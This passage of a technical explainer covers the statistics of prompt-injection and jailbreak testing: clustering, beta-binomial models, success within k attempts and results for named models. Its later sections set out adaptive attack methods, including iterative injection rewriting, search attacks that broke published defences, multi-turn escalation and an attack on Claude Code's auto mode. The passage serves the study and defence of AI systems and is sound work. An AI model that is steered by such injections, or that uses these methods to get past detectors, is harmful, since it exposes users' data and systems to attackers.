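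Anthropic's tables show the clustering because they count both attempts and scenarios. Kaur describes an older disclosure, the model card for Claude 2, that did not give both counts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one response worse than a fixed refusal. That result supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a bad response. It doesn't give the share of responses that were bad, which is the rate relevant to users, and readers can't calculate that share from the card. None of the nine developer disclosures Kaur examined reported the strength of the correlation between related tests.

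The Opus 5 tables also allow a guess at the correlation missing from the Trajectory Labs test. The computer-use results imply an *r* of about 0.07. With either that value or the 0.026 from the coding test, the beta-binomial ceiling for 0 of 720 is about 0.5%, much closer to 0.4% than to 4.1%. That ceiling is too low if Trajectory Labs ran one fixed text ten times in each scenario, because the attacker in the system card could vary its attacks, and varied attacks probably produce matching results less often than identical ones.

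### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a remedy for clustering from the social sciences into language model testing. He treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set that nobody has written down, so that the test measures a general skill. Questions about the same passage of text enter that sample together, and the error bar has to allow for this. If s is the score on a question, s̄ the average score, *n* the number of questions and *c* a cluster, the clustered standard error is

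SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

The first term is the square of the ordinary standard error. The tester computes the second by subtracting the average from every score, multiplying each pair of resulting differences within the same cluster, and adding up the products. When scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. When the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

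Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into several languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. A tester therefore cannot infer the size of the correction just from knowing that the questions are grouped.

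The formula raises the standard error of the Opus 5 computer-use result from 0.14 to 0.52 percentage points. The 14 scenarios averaged 1.07 successes each. The broken scenario had all 15 successes, 13.93 above the average, and each of the others had none, 1.07 below it. Squaring these 14 differences, adding them, taking the square root and dividing by the 2,800 attempts gives 0.52 points, nearly all of it due to the broken scenario.

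The usual 95% interval around 0.54% would then run from below zero to about 1.5%. The impossible lower end is a sign that the method is unreliable here, since it needs many clusters and a single one holds every success. If a test produces no successes, the method fails completely because the clustered standard error is zero, as is the ordinary one.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model does not depend on a bell curve. It describes how the results arise at two levels, the scenario and the attempt. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses such models for repeated tests of a single AI system. The simplest is the beta-binomial model. Each scenario *j* has its own success rate, θ_j, drawn from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. The number of successes in *m* attempts, y_j, then follows from that rate:

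θ_j ~ Beta(a, b)

y_j ~ Binomial(m, θ_j)

The average success rate over all scenarios is a/(a + b), and the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). In a Bayesian version, the tester also chooses a prior for *a* and *b*, and software calculates which values are plausible given the results. This gives ranges for the average rate and the correlation, and a prediction for a scenario that nobody has run yet. When a scenario has only a few attempts, the statistical model moves that scenario's estimated rate towards the average of the others, because three successes in ten attempts could easily be luck.

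The tester still has to decide what counts as one scenario. Two prompts with different wording may test the same weakness, so distinct prompts can form clusters too. Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, built a model that works out the groups itself. It proceeds in five steps:

1. Software converts each attack prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
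2. The model draws a possible number of groups at random and sorts the prompts into that many groups by similarity.
3. It gives each group one success rate, starting from a uniform prior and updating it with the results of 25 runs of each prompt.
4. It averages the rates over groups, so a dozen near-copies of one attack count once.
5. It repeats this 10,000 times and gives more weight to the groupings that fit the results better.

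Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of attack and two small open language models. It predicted the results for held-out prompts better than a statistical model without groups in all eight cases. That was a weak comparison, because the model without groups assumed the same success rate for every prompt. Even so, the result is good evidence that prompts in a typical attack collection are not independent. Some apparent differences between types of language model became less certain once the team allowed for the variation.

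A hierarchical model cannot recover a correlation that the data do not contain. When 0 of 720 attacks succeed, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior and the grouping. If a tester treats the 72 scenarios as separate groups, each with ten failed attacks and a uniform prior, which has a mean success rate of 50%, the estimated average success rate is 1 in 12, or 8.3%. If the tester puts all the scenarios in one group, the estimate is 0.14%. Anyone who reports a Bayesian result for a test with no successful attacks should therefore show how it changes under other reasonable priors.

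### What studies of repeated prompts measured

Published advice on how many times to repeat a safety prompt ranges from once to 50 times, and one team found that repeats are close to independent. Most of the disagreement arises because the studies estimated different things.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model received every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, which made 70,080 responses. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across their 20 responses, depending on the model.

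For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. The majority of three runs matched it 95.1% of the time, and the majority of ten matched it 97.8%. Larsen also held the temperature fixed and compared single runs with the majority of five. Single runs agreed with that majority 98.7% of the time at a temperature of zero and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Larsen therefore recommends one run at a temperature of zero and more at higher temperatures.

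These figures show how often a single run gives a request its most common label, but a claim about rare failures requires estimating how often the model fails. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so its most common label was refusal even though the model complied fully 15% of the time. If a model obeys a request once in 100 runs, a single run will give the most common label, and so miss the failure, 99% of the time.

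*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) estimated failure rates by running about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories on four models, with 100 runs of each prompt at a temperature of zero and fewer at higher temperatures. The repeated runs exposed failures that three runs per prompt had missed, and the share of prompts with no failures fell for every model. Broadwater reports that the estimates settle after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt and suggests that testers could stop there.

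An estimate can stop changing much as runs are added and still be imprecise. Suppose the correlation between runs of a prompt is 0.3. Twenty runs of each of 90 prompts then give about as much information as 269 independent tests, and 100 runs of each give about as much as 293. The estimate would barely move, because more repeats cannot reduce the uncertainty from having only 90 prompts. For a single prompt, 50 runs without a failure still leave a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate. Broadwater treats the runs as independent for simplicity and cautions that the error bars may be too narrow if they are not.

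Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested independence more directly. They sent 174 prompts with injected instructions to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, and sampled two responses to each. They found that the results varied 1.24 times as much as independent attempts would, and concluded that repeated attempts are "close to independent".

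That conclusion holds only for pairs. With two responses per prompt, the design effect is 1 + *r*, so a ratio of 1.24 suggests a correlation of about 0.24. With ten repeats per scenario, the same correlation would give a design effect of 3.2, making 720 attempts equivalent to about 228 independent ones. Aljumaily and colleagues found a sign of this effect. They calculated that an attacker using the most effective type of attack would succeed at least once in ten attempts 99.6% of the time if the attempts were independent, but 93.6% of the time by resending one prompt. A beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.24 and a 50% success rate predicts about 95% for resending one prompt. They did not keep the raw samples, so nobody can now calculate the correlation exactly.

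Repeats can be both independent and clustered. If a scenario has a fixed success rate of 7.5%, each new run has a 7.5% chance of success regardless of earlier results, so the repeats are independent within that scenario. They are still correlated as evidence about scenarios in general, because they all share that scenario's rate. Broadwater's 100 runs are therefore useful for estimating how often a model fails on a particular prompt, but much less useful for estimating its failure rate on prompts outside the test.

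### Dividing a fixed budget

If adding a new scenario takes no more effort than repeating an old one, the tester should run every scenario once. The effective sample size then equals the number of attempts, as long as the scenarios are not near-copies. In Miller's example, question difficulty is evenly spread and *r* is one third. Asking each question four times halves the variance, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions and asking each one once also halves the variance, with half as many runs.

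Lowering the temperature can make the repeats agree, but Miller shows that it can also turn variation between repeats into variation between questions, which more repeats cannot reduce. In one of his examples, a temperature of zero triples the part of the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Testing at a lower temperature may also measure a different configuration from the one customers use.

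New scenarios usually cost more than repeats, since someone has to build the files and tools and check that the attack can work. If building a scenario costs as much as *C* runs, the most precise estimate of the average rate comes from about this many repeats of each:

m = √[ C × (1 − r) / r ]

If a scenario costs as much as 20 runs, the best number of repeats is about 20 when *r* is 0.05, eight when it is 0.25, and four or five when it is 0.5. A tester who doesn't know the correlation can estimate it from a pilot with at least two attempts per scenario. If the pilot has no successes, 0.25 is a cautious assumption. It is close to the values from *Who Gets Named* and from Aljumaily and colleagues, is well above those implied by the Opus 5 tables, and leads to spending more of the budget on new scenarios.

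A larger share of attempts should go to repeats when the aim is to find and fix individual weaknesses. A tester who made ten attempts at the one computer-use scenario where Opus 5 failed would have seen no failure 46% of the time, and would need 39 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

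## What changes when an attacker can try again

A success rate of 0.2% per attempt measures the risk from an attacker who tries only once. Most attackers can plant another injection if the first one fails, so testers also report *success within k attempts*, the probability that at least one of k attempts on a scenario succeeds.

### From one attempt to k attempts

At a success rate of *p*, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, the chance of a clean test. The attacker succeeds at least once in every other case:

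success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When k × *p* is small, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is close to k × *p*, so 15 attempts at 0.2% each give about a 3% chance. As k × *p* grows, the chance rises more slowly, because successes after the first don't count.

The formula assumes that every scenario has the same *p*. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time in one scenario and 19% of the time in another. In 15 attempts at each, the attacker breaks the first scenario with probability 14.0% and the second with probability 95.8%, which averages 54.9%. Putting the average rate of 10% into the formula gives 79.4%. The attacker expects the same number of successes either way, an average of 1.5 per scenario, but in the uneven case most of them land in a scenario that is already broken.

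Any set of unequal rates has the same effect. As *p* rises, each further increase adds less to 1 − (1 − *p*)^k than the one before, so the average over several rates is lower than the value at the average rate (mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality). For two attempts, the gap is exactly the variance of the rates:

average of [1 − (1 − p_i)²] = 1 − (1 − p̄)² − variance of p_i

In the example the variance is 0.0081, so the chance of success within two attempts is 18.19%, compared with 19% from the formula. Clustering raises the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures, but for a known average rate it lowers the chance that an attacker succeeds over repeated attempts. The second effect holds only if later attempts are no better than earlier ones, which is not true of an attacker who revises the attack after each failure.

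### Fifteen attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an indirect prompt injection benchmark built from attacks that people wrote for its public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions. The benchmark's fifteen attempts are fifteen different attacks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

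In July 2026, Anthropic published results from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in the Opus 5 system card. In September, it published results from 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks in the Claude Fable 5.1 system card. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Within 15, measured | Within 15, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
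| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Every measured figure is lower than the formula predicts, as expected if some scenarios are weaker than others. The gap is largest for GPT-5.6 Sol. A beta-binomial model reproduces its measured 20.0% when the correlation between attempts in the same scenario is about 0.18.

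For the Claude models, rounding could explain much of the gap. A published 0.2% could be any rate from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the formula gives 2.2% to 3.7% over that range. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also published the counts, which add up to 5 successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At that rate the formula gives 1.05%, which agrees with the measured 1.0%.

The agreement could arise even if Fable 5.1's weaknesses were unevenly spread. If all five successes had come from one of the 37 scenarios, success within 15 attempts would still have been about 0.9%, because an attacker with such a low success rate seldom succeeds twice in 15 tries. Anthropic's breakdown suggests that the weaknesses were uneven, since success within 15 attempts was 4.1% when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use.

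Opus 5's figure more than doubled between July and September, from 2.0% to 4.8%, with no new version of the model. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks. The September test also ran with classifiers that can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8, so the newer attacks may not account for the whole rise.

Fable 5.1's 1.0% was the lowest result in September, and the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had 9.2%. Three weeks later Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card. In December, Gray Swan opened a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on it, 2.3% within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst, 94.3%. Gray Swan updates its attacks after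 new competitions, so Argon's 2.3% and Fable 5.1's 1.0% probably come from different tests and can't be used to rank the two models.

The formula can be badly wrong over a longer series of attempts. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% for 100.

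### Forecasting beyond the attempts that were run

Few testers can run 1,000 attempts at every scenario, so researchers have looked for ways to use smaller tests to predict how likely an attacker is to succeed when k, the number of attempts, is large.

*Best-of-N sampling* is the name for an attack that makes N attempts and keeps the best result. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes the beta-binomial model, with harmful requests in place of scenarios and α and β as the parameters of the beta distribution. The expected share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then approximately

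[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent α depends on how many requests have rates close to zero. If α is 0.5, for example, four times as many attempts halve the unbroken share. The approximation is for large N, and the paper also gives the size of the first correction, α(α + 2β − 1)/(2N).

The Opus 4.5 figures allow a rough check of the assumption. A beta distribution that matches the results at one and ten attempts has an α of about 1.15 and a β of about 23. It predicts 85% within 100 attempts, closer to the measured 63% than the simple formula's 99% but still far too high. (This calculation uses the exact expression, since the correction at N = 100 is still about 27%.)

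A cruder model fits the published figures better than a beta distribution does. If each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the overall success rate is 4.7% in one attempt, 34.0% within ten and 63% within 100, almost exactly as published. Under a beta distribution, every scenario breaks eventually. The two models are nearly indistinguishable at ten attempts, but at 1,000 the beta distribution predicts 99% and the cruder model 63%. A tester's extrapolation from ten attempts per scenario therefore depends largely on which distribution they choose.

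Extreme value theory assumes less about the whole distribution because it models only the top end. Engineers use it to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies it to a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model answers the query with a particular unwanted output. A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate this chance directly, without waiting for the output to appear. The method then uses the pattern among the highest probabilities in the test to estimate the higher ones that a larger set of queries would contain.

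To test the forecasts, the researchers chose thresholds that fewer than one in *m* queries exceeded, so an evaluation would usually contain no such query. They used the probabilities of revealing keywords because those of complete outputs tended to be very small. The forecasts of how many queries would exceed the threshold were effective in every setting. An alternative method, which assumed that the probabilities followed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), moderately underestimated the extremes and severely underestimated the frequency of bad queries. The second error was larger because, on a bell curve, a small error in where the extremes lie becomes a large error in how often they occur. For example, moving a threshold from 4 to 4.5 standard deviations above the average makes crossing it about nine times rarer.

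*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) asks how likely it is that the worst of *n* future queries has a failure rate above some threshold τ. If a share *q* of all queries is that bad, the answer has a familiar form:

P(worst of n queries exceeds τ) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If one query in 10,000 makes the model fail more than a tenth of the time, a service that receives 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of getting at least one such query. Extreme value theory gives an estimate of *q* when the test contained no such query.

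The results in both papers hold only if future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. That is plausible for ordinary users but doubtful for an attacker, who picks queries because they are unusual. Agents add another difficulty, because the chance that an agent sends a file depends on a series of actions and tool results and can't be calculated from the token probabilities of one reply.

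In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) forecast how many attempts a prompt will take to produce an unsafe response. If each response is independently unsafe 1% of the time, the first unsafe one takes 100 attempts on average. A lower bound of 11 attempts is correct 90% of the time, because the probability that the first ten responses are all safe is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. In practice nobody knows the rate, and if it is one in a million, a test of ten responses will almost never produce an unsafe one.

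Davidov and colleagues borrow methods from medical researchers, who have the same problem when a trial ends while most patients are still alive. They train a program to predict from a prompt how many responses it will take to get an unsafe one, then correct its predictions using a separate set of calibration prompts. For each calibration prompt, they set a maximum number of responses in advance and sample until an unsafe response appears or they reach the maximum. They then estimate how often the predicted lower bounds are too high, giving extra weight to prompts that were unlikely to receive enough samples for a check, and choose the highest bounds whose estimated error rate stays within the target.

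The method doesn't require the responses to one prompt to be independent of each other. It does require the prompts themselves to be independent draws from one distribution, and the sampling limits must not depend on the responses. If the target error rate is α, there are *n* calibration prompts, and no weight exceeds γ, then with probability 1 − δ the bound is correct for at least this share of future prompts:

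1 − α − √[ (2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n ]

The last term can be large. Even in the most favorable case, where no weight is above 1, a 90% target with a δ of 5% guarantees only about 76% coverage with 1,000 calibration prompts and about 85% with 10,000. These are minimums, and the real coverage may be closer to the target. In experiments with Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, on prompts that can lead to toxic text, Davidov and colleagues' method gave more informative bounds and more reliable risk estimates than the methods they compared it with.

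### How many tests a claim about k attempts needs

Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of success within 15 independent attempts. The single-attempt rate then has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^15 ≤ 0.01, so p ≤ 1 − 0.99^(1/15) ≈ 0.067%

Establishing a ceiling that low takes 4,472 clean tests, about 15 times the 299 needed for a ceiling of 1% on a single attempt. The number of tests needed rises in proportion to k.

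| Attempts the attacker gets | Highest rate per attempt | Clean independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 2,981 |
| 15 | 0.067% | 4,472 |
| 100 | 0.010% | 29,808 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010% | 298,073 |

Fable 5.1's result on the Gray Swan benchmark would not support the claim, although the measured figure is 1.0%. Even if the runs were independent, five successful attacks in 7,124 runs give a 95% upper bound of about 0.15% per attempt, which corresponds to a 2.2% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts.

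A tester can also drop the assumption that attempts at the same scenario are independent. The tester builds 299 scenarios, makes 15 attempts at each and counts the scenarios in which any attempt succeeds. If there are none, the upper bound on the chance of success within 15 attempts at a similar scenario is 1%, however strongly the attempts within a scenario are correlated. This takes 4,485 runs, only 13 more than are needed when attempts are assumed to be independent. Most of the extra work is building 299 different scenarios.

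Trajectory Labs' test already has this design. None of its 72 scenarios was broken, which supports a ceiling of 4.1% on the chance of success within ten attempts, however correlated the attempts are. The ceiling for a single attempt does depend on that correlation. Anthropic could therefore make fewer assumptions in stating a ceiling for ten attempts than for a single attempt, provided that the attacker uses the ten attempts as the testers did.

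### Choosing k for a threat

Published tests use very different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 gave the attacker ten attempts per scenario in the browser and 200 in coding. Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists scores for safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, based on the chance of a break within one attempt, although someone seeking forbidden instructions from a chatbot can usually ask again. One attempt may be a whole conversation, which could make the score less lenient than it looks.

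The right k depends on what a failure costs the attacker. An attacker who has one chance to get a document in front of one agent is best described by the single-attempt rate. If each failed attempt has a probability *d* of being noticed and ending the attack, the attacker succeeds before being caught with probability

p / [p + (1 − p) × d]

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success (*p*) and each failure has a 5% chance of being detected (*d*), the attacker has a 3.9% chance of succeeding before being caught. This is about the same as the chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts with no risk of detection. As long as *p* is much smaller than *d*, 1/*d* is a reasonable choice for *k*, the number of attempts to assume. Assuming 15 attempts therefore suits a defender who notices roughly one failed injection in 15 and can keep the attacker from returning under another name. If a company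 never reviews its agents' logs, the risk of detection doesn't limit how many times an attacker can try.

Sending one email to a thousand inboxes is a different case because each agent reads the text only once. At Fable 5.1's average rate of 0.07%, the expected number of compromised agents is 0.7 per mailing, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. If the agents' responses are independent, a mailing has about a 50% chance of compromising at least one agent. If the outcome depends entirely on the email's wording, about seven mailings in 10,000 compromise all thousand agents and the rest compromise none. This difference matters to a defender who could recover from one stolen inbox but not from a thousand. Testers can learn which case is closer to the truth by running each attack text many times, so repeats of one attack are more useful here than in a test of the average rate.

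Anthropic calls the 200 attempts in its coding test a "deliberately permissive" assumption, because real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and risk detection with each attempt. This reasoning fits a company's private agent, whose tools and instructions outsiders can't see, but it is less convincing for Claude Code, which attackers can install and attack on their own machines. The intended victim sees none of the failed attempts, although Anthropic might notice them on its servers. For such attackers, success within 200 attempts seems a better guide than success within 15. In the July coding test, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 200 attempts in 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%).

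Once an attacker has privately found an attack that works, how often it works again matters much more than the average success rate across all attacks. In the one computer-use scenario where Opus 5 failed, attacks worked 7.5% of the time. An email that worked at that rate would compromise about 75 agents in a thousand.

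## What a fixed set of attacks leaves untested

An attacker who has found an email that works 7.5% of the time will keep sending it, but a tester's ceiling applies to the average success rate of attacks from the same source as those in the test. Most published tests use a *fixed attack set*, meaning attacks chosen beforehand and not changed in response to the model. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker revises the attack based on how the target responds.

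### The average attack and the chosen attack

Suppose attack *a* makes up a share q(a) of the population from which the tester draws, and succeeds with probability p(a). The test estimates the average:

p̄ = Σ q(a) × p(a)

An attacker who knows which attack is best succeeds at the largest p(a), not the average. The average can be at most 0.4% even if one attack works every time, as long as that attack makes up no more than 0.4% of the population. Drawing more attacks helps only if the dangerous one is in the population. If its share is 0.1%, then 2,995 random draws have a 95% chance of including it.

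The average can still be the right figure. A company that wants to know how often its agents will fall for injections already on the web needs a random sample of those injections, and unusually clever attacks would mislead it. Auto mode's classifier missed 7% of the attacks in Apollo Research's test, but Anthropic warns against treating that as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The zero in the 720-attempt evaluation needs the same caution, because its attacks came from a search against an older model.

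### Original and adapted injections on the same tasks

How much a fixed set of attacks misses depends on how much an attacker gains by revising them. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this gain with injections from real websites. Its benchmark has 38,675 pairs of web pages, one with an injection and one without, and 32,187 of the injections come from pages that a working browser agent had read.

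They ran seven agents on 1,024 of the tasks in a sandbox, a sealed environment with files, messages and invented private data. Each agent first met the original injection. If it resisted, three programs prepared another attempt:

1. A verifier compared the agent's answer and the state of the sandbox with the attacker's goal, and listed the parts still unmet.
2. A language model read the record of the run and explained why the attack had failed.
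3. Another model rewrote the injection's wording, format or position on the page. It could not alter the user's task or the rest of the page.

The search stopped at the first success or after 64 attempts. The last column of the table below applies the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^64 to the average success rate for one attempt, *p*. The result is the highest success rate that 64 attempts could reach at that average without revision.

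| Agent's model | Original injection, one attempt | Adapted, within 64 attempts | Unrevised, within 64 attempts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 31% |

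Revision clearly helped against GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, even allowing for the uncertainty in their single-attempt rates, each of which rests on five or six successes. It also helped against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The totals after 64 attempts don't show this, because repeated attempts alone could explain them, but after eight attempts the attacker had succeeded on 78.91% of tasks, and eight unrevised attempts could have reached at most 28%. For Sonnet 5, repeated attempts alone might explain the rise. Chen and colleagues compare one attempt with 64, so the adaptive attacker benefits from both revision and extra attempts. A control that resent each original injection 64 times would have separated the two effects.

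The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Some of the attackers' goals required only a change in the agent's answer, while others required a change to files, messages or other application data. Adapted attacks achieved 40.57% of the answer goals and 7.90% of the data goals against Sonnet 5, and 81.43% and 28.52% against GPT-5.5. The rates for data goals are the better comparison for a test like Trajectory Labs', which counted only irreversible harm.

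A fixed set of attacks can also mislead a developer about a safeguard. Chen and colleagues put a detector in front of the Flash-Lite agent, and it blocked 94.53% of the pages carrying original injections. Against adapted injections, the detector lowered the attacker's success rate within 64 attempts only from 93.55% to 84.18%. It also raised the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, counting each unbroken task as 64 attempts, and that delay is useful to a defender who watches for failed attacks.

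Even attackers who never study a particular agent change their methods. Chen and colleagues recorded when each injection appeared and sorted the injections by type of attack, place on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 21, 2026. A test set frozen at the end of 2025 would contain none of the 133 new ones. Their collection also has gaps. They found candidate pages with a detector and a list of telltale phrases, so the collection leaves out any injection that both missed.

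### Defences that held until someone attacked them

In late 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (a jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model break its rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025).

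In each of their attacks, the attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the most promising texts to write the next batch. In the version they used most for prompt injection, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new injections after reading earlier ones and the target's responses, with up to 800 queries per task.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show how little a fixed attack can reveal. Nasr and colleagues tested the model with no defence and with each of seven defences, on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The benchmark's standard attack succeeded 0% of the time in all eight setups, so on that test alone they would have looked equally safe. The search succeeded on 47% to 81% of tasks, depending on the setup, and the median successful search took 38 to 110 queries.

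If the standard attack fails on all 80 selected tasks and the tasks are independent, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 3.7%. The search still succeeded against the undefended model on 75% of tasks, because it produced texts outside the population that bound describes.

Some developers had trained their defences on known attacks, which makes a test with similar attacks even less informative. Attacks on one such model, MetaSecAlign, had a reported success rate of 2% on the standard benchmark, but the search reached 96%. OpenAI has since taken this approach much further with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models while they trained to resist. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's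 direct prompt injections.

That is a real improvement against a strong attacker. But GPT-Red had finished training by then, so it could not adapt to the defender's later changes. Attacks from other sources succeeded much more often against GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3.1% on Gray Swan's July benchmark and 19.03% in Trajectory Labs' test in Full Access mode. The tests also differ in the kind of injection and in what counts as success, so unfamiliar attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 0.05% failure rate does not hold for prompt injection in general.

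Nasr and colleagues conclude that the strongest support a test can give a defence is a determined attempt to break it that fails. Some defences, which suit only some tasks, make the agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues did not test these because most of their attacks could not have succeeded against them, whatever the text said.

### One message or a whole conversation

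An attacker can learn from a refusal what to change next. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the networking company Cisco, compared 15 commercial models under two kinds of attack. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 prompts and gave one reply to each. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a role or escalate gradually. This test made 6,986 attacks on the 15 models over 1,456 conversations. Much of the study concerns harmful content such as hate speech, so it is better evidence about persistent attackers in general than about injections hidden in web pages.

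Across models, attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% in a single turn and from 7.89% to 88.30% over multiple turns. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate, 2.19%, which rose to 11.16% over multiple turns. The rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell for three Amazon models, including Nova 2 Lite, which dropped from 34.05% to 7.89%, the lowest multi-turn rate of any model.

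The Amazon results are odd if the multi-turn figure measures what a persistent attacker can do, because such an attacker can always open with a strong single prompt and should never do worse than someone limited to one message. The two tests probably gave these results because they used different prompts and goals, and the conversations omitted some that worked well on the Nova models. Conley and Chang's analysis, which they call comparative rather than causal, doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, but it does show that a model's rank in one test can be a poor guide to its rank in the other. For Nova 2 Lite, a cautious buyer should use the 34% figure.

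The multi-turn error bars are probably too narrow, because each conversation contained about five attacks and the calculation treats them as independent. The study tested models without the filters that products usually add. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said that such filters reduce the risk but don't remove it.

### Five runs of a new attack on auto mode

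In August 2026, Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode, which part of the 720-attempt evaluation had also targeted. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Rehberger ran three variants of the attack five times each, and that they succeeded three, three and four times.

Fifteen runs may seem a weak answer to 720. But if an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of three or more successes in five runs is

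10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At a rate of 0.4%, this probability is about 0.6 in a million. Even at 4.1%, the upper bound if attempts are fully correlated, it is about 1 in 1,500. So no one can claim that every attack on this configuration succeeds at most 0.4% of the time. Rehberger's attack does not contradict the narrower claim about attacks similar to the 72 scenarios, because it was not one of them. Crosley likewise concludes that the clean test and the working attack are both genuine.

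Rehberger had good reason to publish only an attack that worked, so his results don't show how well the average attack does. But selection cannot explain them, because someone whose attacks each succeed 0.4% of the time would have to try about 1.6 million of them, five runs each, to expect one result this good.

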